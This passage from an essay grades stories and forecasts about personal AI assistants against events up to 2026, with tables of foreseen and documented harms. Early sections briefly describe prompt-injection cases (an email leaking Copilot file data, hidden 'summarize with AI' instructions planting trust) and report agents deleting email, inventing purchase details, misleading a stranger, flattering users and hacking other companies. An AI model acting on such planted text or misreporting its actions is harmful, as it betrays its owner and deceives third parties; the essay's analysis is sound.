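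The defenses of the 1990s don't transfer well to prompt injection, because they restrained a visiting program. In these attacks only text comes from outside, and the owner's own agent acts on it with all the access the owner has given it, so any limit has to apply to that agent. A useful personal agent reads private data, receives text from strangers and sends information out, a combination that Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, warned is the most dangerous.

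In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal information from its user's files. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. In December 2025 OpenAI said that prompt injection, like scams on the web, was unlikely ever to be completely solved.

Advertisers have also used the technique, much as Lanier expected. In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers reported that dozens of companies had hidden instructions behind "summarize with AI" buttons on websites, telling a visitor's assistant to remember the company as a trustworthy source. The report covered attempts, so it is unclear how many assistants followed the instructions.

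Sentinel should limit the damage if a message fools Muse, because the message can't approve a purchase on the owner's behalf. Sentinel helps less if the owner has already permanently approved an action.

### Counting the harms

A harm counts as foreseen if one of the stories or warnings described something recognizably similar. It counts as documented if, by December 2026, a user of a real product had reported it or outsiders had demonstrated it. This section covers only harms that involve an assistant, agent or companion, so it excludes ordinary data breaches.

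| Harm | Who foresaw it | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does damage while obeying | Weld and Etzioni | OpenClaw's deletion of email |
| It reads more than its owner meant to share | Norman | Muse and private messages |
| Hostile text turns it against its owner | Norman | The flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Buyers expect more than it can do | Norman | Siri's delayed features |
| Sellers try to manipulate it | Lanier | Instructions behind "summarize" buttons |
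| It misjudges when to interrupt | The "Digital Me" scenario, SWAMI | Muse's unsought advice |
| It exposes other people's affairs | SWAMI | The sister's Signal message |
| It flatters its owner | Adams | The ChatGPT update of April 2025 |
| People become dependent on it | Card, Jonze | Users of companion apps and ChatGPT |
| It makes up facts | Nobody | Muse's false purchase details |
| It misleads strangers in its owner's name | Nobody | The buyer of Matt Robb's keyboard |
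| It harms a child who confides in it | Nobody | The lawsuits against Character.AI |
| Its maker changes or withdraws it | Nobody | Replika and GPT-4o |
| It narrows its owner's tastes | Lanier | None found |
| Criminals use it to burgle or blackmail people | SWAMI | None found |
| An incomplete automatic record damages a career | SWAMI | None found |
| People with outdated devices get worse care | SWAMI | None found |
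| It leaves its owner for reasons of its own | Jonze | None found |

The totals make a two-way table:

| | Documented | Not documented |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseen | 9 | 5 |
| Not foreseen | 4 | Unknown |

Someone foresaw nine of the 13 documented harms (69 percent), which means that nine of the 14 foreseen harms have happened (64 percent). Nobody can list the harms that no one imagined and that never happened, so there is no way to tell whether the forecasters did better than chance.

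Critics warned of seven of the 13 harms. The novels, films and scenarios cover three: flattery, dependence and badly timed interruptions. The corporate films and advertisements cover none.

A stricter grader would reject two of the matches with Norman's warnings, because he worried about agents' access to private records only in general and his hostile email contained a program rather than a sentence. Without those matches, the critics and storytellers together foresaw seven of the 13 harms, or 54 percent. Counting hostile text and manipulation by sellers as one harm, since both use the same trick, makes almost no difference.

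The table omits the possible mixing of accounts because nobody outside Meta knows whether it happened. If it did, it roughly resembles a SWAMI story in which a bus passenger nearly gets the wrong injection because he has picked up someone else's health monitor.

### Why they missed what they missed

Perhaps storytellers overlooked ordinary mistakes because they expected software to be powerful or malicious. This fits some of the fiction. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL reports a fault that isn't there, then kills to protect its mission. Muse, by contrast, had nothing to gain by inventing purchases.

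The critics described ordinary mistakes very well. Neither the softbot that deletes documents nor the agent that recommends a Chinese restaurant is malicious. Fears of power and bad intent weren't mistaken either. Companies did hide instructions for other people's assistants. According to Paul, OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed cases in which their own agents unexpectedly hacked other companies. Those cases aren't in the table because the agents weren't anyone's personal assistant, but they come close to the runaway systems of science fiction.

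Another possibility is that storytellers thought only about the owner and left out everybody else. This is true of the corporate films, in which callers are pleasant and no one minds dealing with Phil. The products have the same gap. Muse asks its owner for permission, but nobody asks the sister who wrote on Signal. Nobody warned the man who, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* (2026), drove half an hour for a keyboard and went home without it.

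It explains the four misses poorly, because only the misled buyer is an outsider. SWAMI also covered outsiders, including Claire and the colleague at the station.

The four misses seem to have two other sources. Made-up facts and misled strangers both come from software that writes fluently whether or not it has the information. They are closely related, since "Yep, I'm here!" was itself a made-up fact. Before language models, a program that lacked an answer usually returned an error or nothing, and even the critics assumed that an agent's report of its own actions would be true.

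The harm to children and the sudden loss of a companion depend on decisions by the company that runs the service, such as whom to admit and which model to retire. Weld and Etzioni's softbot obeys its user, and the companies in *Her* and "Be Right Back" barely appear. Lanier came closest to foreseeing this, but the companies he feared were advertisers trying to influence the agent from outside.

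## Why stories err in the same directions

The storytellers had different employers and purposes, yet their stories all scored much higher for capability than for reach. *Knowledge Navigator* scores 93 percent for capability and 43 for reach, Sal's morning scores 83 and 33, and the "Digital Me" scores 80 and 0. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because nobody can use a product before it exists. But most of the predictions that gave a date also came true late, and the cheerful stories left out much the same things, such as bills, mistakes and people who say no. Random errors would have been spread more evenly in both directions.

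Five causes seem to account for most of this, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Details that persuade

Each detail a storyteller adds makes a scene more convincing and less likely to happen. The chance that two things both happen is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

The last term can't be more than 1, so the pair can't be likelier than A alone. Suppose a scene needs five things to come true, each has a chance of 0.8, and none affects the others. The chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the scene is unlikely even though each detail is likely.

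The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1983 that professionals make this mistake too. They questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them analysts by trade. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together, although the second can't happen without the first. (These are geometric means, which limit the pull of a few very high answers.)

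A second question, about a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption, produced a smaller gap. Forecasters put the chance of the fall at 0.22 percent, and the chance of the fall together with a dramatic rise in prices at 0.36 percent. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that anyone who thinks about falling oil consumption already has prices in mind. A cause seems to persuade most when it is plausible but hasn't occurred to the audience. They suggested that people estimate how likely the result would be if the cause occurred, and that this higher figure raises their estimate of both happening.

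One objection is that the two groups in Istanbul answered different questions. Anyone who had not thought of Poland got a useful hint from the question that mentioned it, so 0.47 percent may have been the better estimate. This objection doesn't explain the results of other experiments in the same paper, in which people saw both options side by side. In one, 58 percent of 115 students thought a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack.

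Another objection, from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, was that many such errors disappear when people are asked about frequencies, such as how many people out of 100, instead of probabilities, according to Collins in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found that this kind of wording made the error much rarer. Frequency wording is useful for anyone who grades forecasts, but it doesn't protect a film's audience, who see one future and aren't told how many out of 100 would look like it.

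The call from Dimitrios's wife shows the effect. Her conversation with the Digital Me needs software that answers the phone, speaks in his voice and judges from what she says whether to interrupt him. Products now fully do the first two, but nothing on sale fully does the third. Each part has its own grade, so the story scores well even though the whole scene hasn't come true.

A scene also comes true only when its slowest part does. Someone who guesses the date of each part correctly on average will therefore still guess too early a date for the whole scene. This can't be the only reason for delay, since most of the separate claims in *Knowledge Navigator* were late too.

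The figure of 0.33 is probably too low for stories about assistants. Their details often depend on the same invention, as several did on large language models, so they tend to come true together. If five details always came true together, the chance of all five would be 0.8, the same as the chance of one.

### Picturing oneself with the product

People also find an event more likely after they have imagined it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 American presidential election before it took place. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champion. Those who imagined a good season were more likely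 to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's wins and losses did not differ.

Carroll also asked some students to explain the event they had imagined, but this had no further effect on their expectations. Imagining the event was enough, perhaps because an event that comes to mind easily seems likely. The result for wins and losses suggests that imagining may affect expectations of a single vivid moment, such as the invitation, more than expectations of a running total.

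A study of cable television went further and measured what people bought. Propaganda for Change's *Imagine that!* (2015), a page by psychology students at the University of Warwick, reports the results of Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982). Researchers went from door to door when cable was still new to many homes. They told some people about its benefits and asked others to imagine enjoying them. Weeks later, the company offered both groups the service:

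| Response | Told about the benefits | Imagined enjoying them |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a free week | 41.5% | 65.8% |
| Subscribed | 19.5% | 47.4% |

The percentages are consistent with groups of only about 40 people each, so the real difference in subscriptions could plausibly be anything from under 10 percentage points to nearly 50. The two groups were also equally likely to return a postcard asking for more information.

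People who had imagined having cable wanted it more, but were no more likely than the others to think it would become popular. The second result is the most useful for judging forecasts, because it means imagination may be a better explanation for why a person leaves a demonstration wanting the product than for why a whole industry overestimates demand.

AT&T's slogan "You will" invited viewers to imagine themselves in each scene. In one, a person opened a door by voice, which scores 2 for capability and 0 for reach. People can easily imagine wanting this with their arms full of shopping, but find it harder to keep in mind all the other days when a key takes two seconds. The example fits the experiments, but they may not explain it, because nobody seems to have measured what AT&T's viewers believed.

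Imagination evidently wasn't enough to sell AT&T's video phones, which, unlike cable, were useless to a household until somebody else bought one too.

These experiments also cast some doubt on what people say they would like from a future assistant. The 40 Australian workers who described one to Khaokaew and colleagues had to imagine having it first, and imagining it may have been enough to make them want it more.

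### What a plot leaves out

A five-minute film has room for one user and one assistant, and it needs an ending. Kirby (2010) observes in *The Future Is Now*, a study of scientists who advise filmmakers, that plots need working machines to move forward. The exception is a plot about a machine that fails, and even then the ending usually settles whether the machine works. Ordinary trouble, such as a forgotten password, suits neither kind of story because it is too dull to be the plot and slows down any other plot.

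Films also favor interfaces that the audience can see. Christopher Noessel, who studies the interfaces in science fiction films, told Kill Screen that "it's very hard to convey a haptic interface in cinema", meaning one the user feels, such as a watch that taps the wrist. Large screens full of important data are much easier to film. In *Minority Report* (2002), a detective controls a computer by moving his hands in the air, and Steven Spielberg had lights put on Tom Cruise's fingertips so that viewers would understand how the computer tracked his hands.

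Researchers make similar omissions, even though they have no plot to serve. Sanchez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Talk Futures*, reviewed influential papers on how people use computers and analyzed 205 in detail. They complain that studies in the field usually present a prototype without asking how people would come to adopt it. Visions of the distant future become "leaps into the future" that skip the steps in between.

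Tversky and Kahneman give a reason audiences don't notice these gaps. A successful plan follows one path of likely steps, which is easy to picture, but a plan can fail in many ways, each unlikely. If an errand has ten steps and each goes right 95 percent of the time, something will go wrong in about 40 percent of errands, yet no single failure is common enough to seem worth a scene.

Cooltown's paramedic is the best example among the graded claims, because the stranger's medical history appears without anyone having to ask others to cooperate. Maria's bargaining agent and the linked simulations in *Knowledge Navigator* also depend on cooperation that nobody has to ask for. All three claims still earn only a 1 for capability.

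Novelists have more room for such details. A five-minute film would cut something like the bank password that Card's Ender doesn't know.

### What sponsors and filmmakers want

People who pay for a story usually want more from it than accuracy. Kirby studied films whose advisers hoped to see the technology built. He calls the inventions in these films "diegetic prototypes" or "pre-product placements". They exist only in the world of the film but work well there, so audiences come to see them as necessary, harmless and possible.

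Heinlein, whose forecast of space travel Arb's graders marked wrong, advised the makers of *Destination Moon* (1950). He persuaded them to cut a meteor shower, which he considered about as likely as a meteor hitting a parked car. He also added speeches about minerals, patents and the military need to reach the Moon first. The cut is defensible, since a film that included every remote danger would make the trip look too dangerous. But all of his changes made the trip look safer or more worthwhile, and he wanted people to support it.

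Even a fault shown in a film can make a machine more appealing. John Underkoffler, the engineer who designed the gesture-controlled computer in *Minority Report*, suggested that Cruise's character reach out to shake someone's hand and accidentally sweep his data into a corner of the screen. Underkoffler wanted the audience to think that the computer was, if anything, too sensitive. The error message in *Starfire* is a more honest portrayal, because it shows something the software can't do.

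Directors' aims may not suit a technology's supporters. Brett Leonard made *The Lawnmower Man* (1992) partly to show what virtual reality could become, after discussing it with Jaron Lanier and others. But the film's horror plot, in which a man uses virtual reality to try to take over the world's computers, angered many of the technology's promoters.

AT&T's baby in the phone booth shows a sponsor's influence most clearly. The company made its money from calls, so it had good reason to imagine a better phone booth. Company films tend to leave trouble out, but feature films need drama and tend to include whatever trouble makes a good story. For example, Samantha's departure in *Her* gives the love story an ending. It scores 0 for capability and 5 for difficulty.

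Stories without a sponsor can also leave out problems and people. Weiser was describing his research plans, not advertising a product, yet the morning he imagined for Sal is just as free of trouble. Sanchez and colleagues repeat a criticism that his vision mostly reproduced the ideals of the American middle class.

### Remembering the hits

Audiences decide which stories survive, and they seem to prefer the ones that came true. Apple made at least seven films in 1987 and 1988 about computers of the future, set in years from 1992 to 2011. Suppose each had a one-in-five chance of landing within a couple of years of something like Siri. The chance that at least one would do so is:

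1 − 0.8⁷ = 0.79

So a company that was mostly guessing would have a good chance of making one film that later looked prophetic. The figure is only an illustration, because the real films weren't independent guesses and not all of them were about talking assistants.

People can also remember a partly wrong claim as correct, as those who matched Siri's launch to the professor's calendar did.

People also remember some failed predictions, such as flying cars, which became a standard joke because they didn't arrive. People may forget middling predictions most easily, which would make past predictions look more extreme overall than they were.

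### Stories that were never meant as forecasts

The designer Julian Bleecker would probably object to grading many of these stories. In Near Future Laboratory's *Design Fiction* (2009), his account of an essay that helped popularize the term, he defines design fiction as "making things that tell stories". He wanted these things to start conversations about alternative futures, and he found futures about people and how they live far more interesting than "profit and feature sets". Sanchez and colleagues explain that designers with similar aims ask "what if" about futures that may be improbable, because an unlikely future can still be instructive.

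If SWAMI's dark stories and "Be Right Back" made people think harder about data and grief, it doesn't matter much that no gang has burgled someone like Claire or that nobody sells a physically convincing replica of a dead person. The European scenarios, which came with a disclaimer, deserve the same allowance.

The defense doesn't cover AT&T, which told people what was going to happen, or Apple's advertisements for unfinished Siri features. Reeves (2012), in a paper on how researchers imagine ubiquitous computing, argues that it matters how people interpret such visions. The press, for instance, mistook Apple's 1987 film for product strategy. The film's makers didn't break a promise, because they didn't intend to make one, but their intentions don't make the film more accurate.

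A story meant to start a conversation should raise the questions that matter, but the corporate films raised hardly any about who pays, who consents or what happens when the software is wrong. The aim of starting a conversation is therefore a much better excuse for wrong dates and low reach than for leaving people out.

*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) argues that researchers should run controlled experiments on imagined technologies to predict how new technologies will change behavior. The paper builds on earlier studies of public opinion. The public reaction to genetically modified food taught researchers to study in advance whether people would accept a technology, and pollsters later asked about uses of nanotechnology well before these were possible.

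Experiments would avoid some of the trouble with asking people to imagine a product, because participants would have something to react to. Facebook's M, which relied on hidden workers, came close to being such an experiment by accident. It showed both how much people liked the service and how much each errand cost, whereas a film could have shown only how much people liked it.

### Films that helped to build what they showed

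Kirby's cases also complicate the grades because some stories helped cause the events that later made them look accurate. In the film *Threshold*, which opened in September 1981, surgeons give a young woman a permanent artificial heart. Robert Jarvik, who had invented such a heart, designed the one on screen and was among the 11 doctors who advised the filmmakers. In December 1982, surgeons in Utah implanted his heart in a real patient. The film would earn nearly full marks as a forecast, but Jarvik had helped make both the film and the heart that matched its prediction.

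Hermann Oberth, a rocket scientist who needed money for experiments, gained more directly. He advised the director Fritz Lang on *Woman in the Moon* (1929), and the film company paid him to build a rocket for launch at the premiere. Until the 1950s, magazines and journals used stills from the film to illustrate space travel.

The computer in *Minority Report* is the best-documented case. Underkoffler treated it as a real prototype. He invented a language of gestures based partly on sign language and the hand signals of police teams and air traffic controllers, and he trained the actors with videos and a dictionary. Companies that had seen the film then asked whether the computer was real and offered to pay for one. With that money he founded Oblong Industries, which won a contract to develop the technology for the defense company Raytheon.

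Kirby chose cases that show the process at work and relied partly on interviews with people who had gained from it. Underkoffler and Leonard both had reasons to credit the films. Jarvik's heart had already been built and tested in animals, so *Threshold* may have eased public fears without changing the date of the operation. There is good evidence that films can attract money and attention, but weaker evidence that the technology would not have been developed without them.

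*Minority Report* also shows the limits of this influence. The film led to a company and a contract, yet few people work by gesturing at a screen. Storytellers can help get a device built much more easily than they can get people to use it, which would widen the gap between what devices can do and how widely they are used.

Assistants have had similar help. Siri's founders used Apple's film to explain their product, and Sam Altman credits films with inspiring dots. In *Sociotechnical Fictions*, Belsunces extends the idea beyond novels and cinema to fictions within technology development that help turn something imaginary into a real system. John Sculley's phrase "personal digital assistant" may be a small example, since companies then competed to supply what it described.

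### A future that is always just ahead

Weiser's vision of computers built into every room guided researchers for years. Bell and Dourish (2006), in *Yesterday's tomorrows*, observe that most areas of computer science build on past results, whereas ubiquitous computing grew around a shared picture of the future. Because that future always seemed to be just ahead, researchers could keep predicting it without asking whether it had already come in some other form. Bell and Dourish looked at Singapore and South Korea, where people had other ideas about what computing everywhere would mean, and urged researchers to study the messy technology already in daily use.

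Muse and dots now do much of what Gates described in his repeated forecasts of useful agents, two years before his latest deadline. Those forecasts had seemed to fit well the criticism that the predicted future never gets closer. The criticism no longer holds for what the software can do, though it still holds for how many people use it.

The complaint about ignoring the present has held up better. People's existing habits, such as carrying a phone everywhere, hinted at what came instead of Weiser's rooms full of screens and AT&T's fax from the beach. A storyteller who started from a new device was likely to overlook those habits.

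### Foresight or influence?

A story can foresee a product and also help to bring it about, so crediting it properly means estimating how much of the result was its own doing. Let p₁ be the chance that a product arrives by a certain date, given that the story exists, and p₀ the chance that it would have arrived by then if nobody had told the story. If the story never made the product less likely, then:

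Share due to influence = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

If a story's influence increases the chance of a hit from 60 to 70 percent, that influence accounts for one-seventh of the hits. If it increases the chance from 10 to 40 percent, it accounts for three-quarters, and the story deserves more credit for raising money than for predicting the future.

Nobody can observe p₀, because the story has already been told, but it was probably high if people who had never seen the story built the same thing. That seems true of most of AT&T's predictions, since other companies supplied nearly all the services and several already had prototypes. It is probably true of Siri as well, since neither the Defense Department's funding nor the progress in speech recognition depended on the 1987 film.

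Copying can also show in details that a task doesn't require. Any software that screens calls will resemble Phil in some ways, but a bow tie would be much better evidence of influence, because screening calls doesn't require one. Siri has no face, so if the film influenced its makers, it did so through the general idea. Underkoffler, by contrast, carried a particular set of gestures from the screen to a company.

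Timing is weaker evidence. If a story speeds up a technology, that technology should arrive sooner than similar ones that had no famous film. Apple owned *Knowledge Navigator*, had plenty of money and bought a company whose founders admired the film, yet it didn't release a Siri that could hold a proper conversation until 2026. If the film sped up Apple's work, the effect was small.

Researchers could measure stories' influence on customers directly by repeating the cable television study. They would show a film about an assistant to randomly chosen people, give the others a plain description of the same product, and see which group bought more. For engineers and investors, the best available evidence is a record from before the launch of which stories they had in mind, such as Gruber's 2009 keynote.

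Warnings are better evidence of foresight than promises, because a promise can lead people to build what it describes. Weld and Etzioni described a program that deletes its owner's documents to save space, which nobody had any reason to build. If engineers read the warning at all, it should have made the accident less likely. OpenClaw's deletion of Summer Yue's email therefore can't be a product of Weld and Etzioni's influence in the way that Underkoffler's computer was a product of his. But when a warning prevents an accident, there is no case to count, so some of the foreseen harms with no documented case may be false alarms, and others may be accidents that somebody read about in time to prevent.

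## Stories compared with other forecasts of the same thing

When an assistant arrived 15 years later than a film showed, that counts against the film only if another forecast of the same thing came closer. The records of Asimov, Clarke, Heinlein and Kurzweil are of limited use here because their forecasts covered everything from space travel to cancer. Dated forecasts about assistants in particular came from market analysts and company executives, who gave numbers, and from a few people who study the future of AI, who wrote year-by-year scenarios in the 2020s.

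### The market for software agents

In 1994 the British research firm Ovum published a report called "Intelligent agents: the new revolution in software". In *Software Agents*, Hyacinth Nwana of BT's laboratories calculated from Ovum's figures that the firm expected sales of agent software in the United States and Europe to grow from $476 million in 1995 to at least $3.9 billion in 2000. In *Applying Agent Technology*, Jennings and Wooldridge (1995) quoted an unnamed British market researcher's estimate of worldwide sales, which was $37 million in 1994 and $2.6 billion in 2000.

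These estimates can't cover the same things. If both were right, 1995 sales in two regions would have been 13 times worldwide sales the year before. The most likely reason for the gap is that people didn't agree on what an agent was. Nwana complained about an author who counted as an agent any software that redials a busy fax number.

Nobody seems to have measured the market in 2000, so Ovum's forecast can't be graded. The closest thing to a check is a 1999 review by Nwana and Ndumu, *A Perspective on Software Agents Research*, which says that Ovum had "wildly speculated". It lists requests that a useful agent ought to handle, such as "On what date in February did I have lunch with John?", and reports that virtually no system could do so. If that was right, there was little worth selling to ordinary people a year before the deadline. The analysts were about as wrong as Nicholas Negroponte,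 who expected in 1995 that agents would become the main way people used computers, but it is at least clear what to look for in his case.

### Where "half of all searches" came from

The best-known number about voice assistants is a forecast that people would speak half of all searches by 2020. Bill Gates had already made a stronger forecast. CBS News' *Microsoft Says Goodbye To Keyboards* reported that he told students in February 2008 that Microsoft expected more internet searches by speech than by typing within five years. In 1997 he had expected speech to be a standard part of computers within ten years, according to Techdirt's *Bill Gates Still Believes Speech Will Replace Keyboards* (2008). That was half right, because Microsoft built speech recognition into the version of Windows it released in January 2007, but few people used it.

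The version with 50 percent in it began at Baidu, China's largest search company, and changed as people passed it on:

- September 3, 2014: Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, says that searches by voice and picture together will overtake text within five years. Voice then makes up nearly 10 percent of Baidu's searches, according to Gao (2014), in *Voice searches poised for huge growth, Li says*.
- September 17, 2014: Andrew Ng, Baidu's chief scientist, tells a meeting in San Francisco that in five years half of queries will be "on speech or images" (VentureBeat's *AI expert predicts half of web searches will soon be speech and images* (2014)).
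- November 2014: Jennifer Li, Baidu's finance chief, repeats the claim, still with pictures in it, in Fortune's *Baidu's CFO on the future of search* (2014).
- June 2016: Marketing sites report the forecast from a slide presentation by the investor Mary Meeker. They still mention pictures, but the date is now 2020.
- November 3, 2016: A tweet says that "50% of all searches will be voice searches by 2020" and credits comScore, a company that measures internet audiences. The marketing agency Edit reproduces it and treats the forecast as comScore's own.
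- January 2020: Brodie Clark, who works in search marketing, emails comScore to ask. The company replies that it never published the forecast and that it came from Ng.

Within about two years, people repeating the forecast had dropped images from it, applied it to everyone instead of only Baidu's customers, and changed its date from 2019 to 2020. They also credited it to a firm known for measurement instead of to executives who were investing in speech recognition. Another problem, Clark points out, is that typing Chinese on a phone is slow, so Baidu's customers had more reason to search by voice than Google's did.

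A similar figure from 2019 made the claim look as if it had come true. *Nine voice search stats to close out 2019* (2019) reports an Adobe survey in which 48 percent of consumers said they used voice for general web searches. But the 48 percent is a share of people, so it includes anyone who speaks one search a month and types a hundred. Adobe's respondents were probably also keener on voice than most people, since 85 percent of them controlled their phones with it.

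The best measurement of searches themselves came in 2026, when Google's *How people are using AI Mode in the U.S.* put the share made without text at a little over one in six, counting voice, pictures and video together. The figure covers only AI Mode, the part of Google's search where people hold a conversation with a model. People may well speak more there than they do in an ordinary search box. In a blog post on the same data, Google describes it as a share of "searches in the U.S.", which is a much broader claim.

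Seven years after Li and Ng's deadline, the share was about 17 percent on a service that suits talking. A 2014 forecast of no change would have been off by perhaps seven percentage points, instead of 33 for theirs. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different companies in different countries. Their forecast may still come true late, mostly through cameras. Searches with pictures in AI Mode have grown by more than 40 percent a month since it launched in May 2025, probably faster than AI Mode as a whole.

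### Gartner's predictions for 2020

In its yearly list of predictions, published in October 2016, the research firm Gartner (2016) predicted that by 2020 people would do 30 percent of their web browsing sessions without a screen, thanks to devices such as Amazon's Echo. MediaPost's *Gartner Predicts 30% Of Searches Without A Screen In 4 Years* changed the browsing sessions to searches.

Nobody seems to have counted browsing sessions without a screen, but smart speaker ownership gives a rough idea of what the 30 percent forecast required. In 2021 about a third of Americans owned a smart speaker. If they browsed as much as everyone else, they would have had to do 90 percent of their browsing through the speaker for the forecast to come true. Including earphones that answer questions would lower that share a little. But owners mostly asked their speakers to play music, look up quick facts and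 control the lights, so the forecast was almost certainly far too high.

The same list included a prediction that by 2020 the average person would have more conversations with bots than with their spouse, as TechCentral.ie reported in *By 2020, you'll talk more to machines than a spouse*. Whether this came true depends on what counts as a conversation. If a short command such as "Alexa, stop" counts, so does a short remark to a spouse. Even in mid-2025, ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users sent it an average of fewer than four messages a day each, and most couples surely speak to each other more often than that.

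When Gartner presented the list, it said its earlier predictions had been 78 percent accurate, according to CMO's *Gartner's 10 strategic predictions for 2017….and beyond*. Kurzweil rated his own predictions 86 percent accurate, which is a reason to be careful with such figures.

The table uses the same scale of lateness for these forecasts as for the stories. The forecasts are about how much people would use something, so a thing counts as having arrived when its use reaches the forecast level.

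| Forecast | Made | For | Closest measured figure | Stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software sells for $3.9 billion in the US and Europe | 1995 | 2000 | None | |
| More searches spoken than typed (Gates) | 2008 | 2013 | Nearly 10% of Baidu's searches in 2014 | over 3.6 |
| Half of searches by voice or picture (Li and Ng) | 2014 | 2019 | About 17% in Google's AI Mode, 2026 | over 2.4 |
| 30% of browsing sessions without a screen (Gartner) | 2016 | 2020 | A third of Americans owned a smart speaker, 2021 | over 2.5 |
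| More conversations with bots than with a spouse (Gartner) | 2016 | 2020 | Under four ChatGPT messages a day per user, 2025 | over 2.5 |

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) is a detailed history of the five years after it was written. Daniel Kokotajlo was then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organization that studies dangers from future technology. He wrote 2022 first, then took it as given and wrote 2023, and so on, because "most stories are written backwards", from an ending the author has already chosen. He expected reality to diverge from his story quickly, and challenged anyone who held that against him to produce something written in 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate.

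In his story, people in 2022 dream of an assistant that will buy them a USB stick. In 2023 everyone is excited about assistants, but most of the apps don't work, and in 2024 the excitement fades. In 2026 "the age of the AI assistant has finally dawned", and hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots. They ask whether to wear shorts or whether a cover letter sounds professional, and they ask for more toothpaste. Many start to treat the chatbot as a friend. Some have an avatar that plays video games with them and talks about the game.

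Kokotajlo published a later scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and others. It is mainly about the danger of AI that improves itself, but it opens in mid-2025 with ordinary consumer agents. Companies advertise them as a "personal assistant" that can handle requests like "order me a burrito on DoorDash" or add up a month's expenses in a spreadsheet. The agents ask before they buy anything, and they "struggle to get widespread usage".

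The table grades the claims about assistants from both scenarios, with reach for the United States.

| Story | Claim | Difficulty | First product to do it in full | Capability | Reach | Stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | A chatbot gives useful advice on clothes, cover letters and the like | 3 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 2021 | A chatbot orders toothpaste when asked | 3 | ChatGPT agent, 2025 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
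| 2021 | Assistants do paid work well enough for companies to buy them | 3 | Claude Code, 2025 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2021 | People treat chatbots as friends | 1 | Replika, 2017 | 2 | 0 | |
| 2021 | An avatar plays several video games with its owner and talks about them | 4 | None yet | 1 | 0 | over 1.0 |
| *AI 2027* | An agent orders a burrito or adds up a spreadsheet | 1 | OpenAI's Operator, 2025 | 2 | 0 | |
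| *AI 2027* | It asks before it buys | 1 | OpenAI's Operator, 2025 | 2 | 0 | |

The 2021 story scores 90 percent for capability and 30 percent for reach, much like the older stories, but its dates are far more accurate. Three of the four functions it dated arrived early, and the fourth is at most slightly late so far. Toothpaste is the clearest error about reach, since Kokotajlo listed it among the things that hundreds of millions of people ask for. The zero for friendship is too harsh. Pew found that 4 percent of American adults have used a chatbot for company. That is about ten million people, which is "many" on any ordinary reading.

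In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo graded his own predictions. He counted those about assistants as a success and those about video games as a miss, because he hadn't considered how expensive it would be for a model to process a game's pictures in real time. He also thought he had underestimated the number of chatbot users, which he now put in the billions. His largest error was about propaganda. In his story, AI-made persuasion and censorship split the internet into separate territories by 2026, and he told Collier that he had been "probably just wrong" about that.

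Other people have also judged the 2021 story favorably. Alexander wrote that someone who didn't notice the publication date might take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since (Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*). He was introducing a scenario he had written with Kokotajlo, so he had a reason to be kind. Collier, who finds parts of *AI 2027* implausible, called the earlier predictions "frighteningly accurate".

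The marks in the two rows for *AI 2027* are too generous, because both claims were already true when the scenario came out. Operator could order from DoorDash, and it asked for confirmation. *AI 2027* also made two more interesting claims, that the agents would often bungle their tasks and that few people would use them. Both seem to have been right, though the grading scale has no place for a claim that a product will disappoint. Operator failed about four in ten of the errands in the test on live websites, and personal agents still have a reach of 0 more than a year later. *AI 2027* is the only story here that predicted a low reach, so a reach of 0 counts in its favor.

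Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, also marked the passage on assistants as correct. They cited OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT agent, which showed it booking a trip on Expedia, and added that such agents had indeed struggled to find users. Across the whole scenario, they found that most of the descriptions were on pace, but that progress on the numerical predictions was about 65 percent as fast as predicted.

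A pace of 65 percent is a stretch of about 1.5 (1 ÷ 0.65), compared with a median of 1.3 for *Knowledge Navigator*. The 65 percent figure depends on how they combined the numbers, since the median of the 15 separate predictions was a pace of 84 percent, or a stretch of 1.2. They preferred the lower figure because nearly half of the 15 were about computing power. Readers raised other doubts under the post, and one asked how often companies had to update a model for "frequently" to be right. Open Philanthropy found the same problem with vague words in forecasts from the 1980s.

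### How much the horizon matters

*AI 2027* described the agents of mid-2025 about three months ahead, while Apple's film looked 24 years ahead. If everything takes one and a half times as long as forecasters think, the first forecast is six weeks late, which still fits "mid-2025", and the second is 12 years late. The same proportional error makes the longer forecast look much worse. Even so, short horizons don't guarantee success. The State of AI Report, a yearly review that ends with predictions for the next 12 months, has graded 69 of them since 2018. It counted 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong, which comes to 57 percent on the scale used here.

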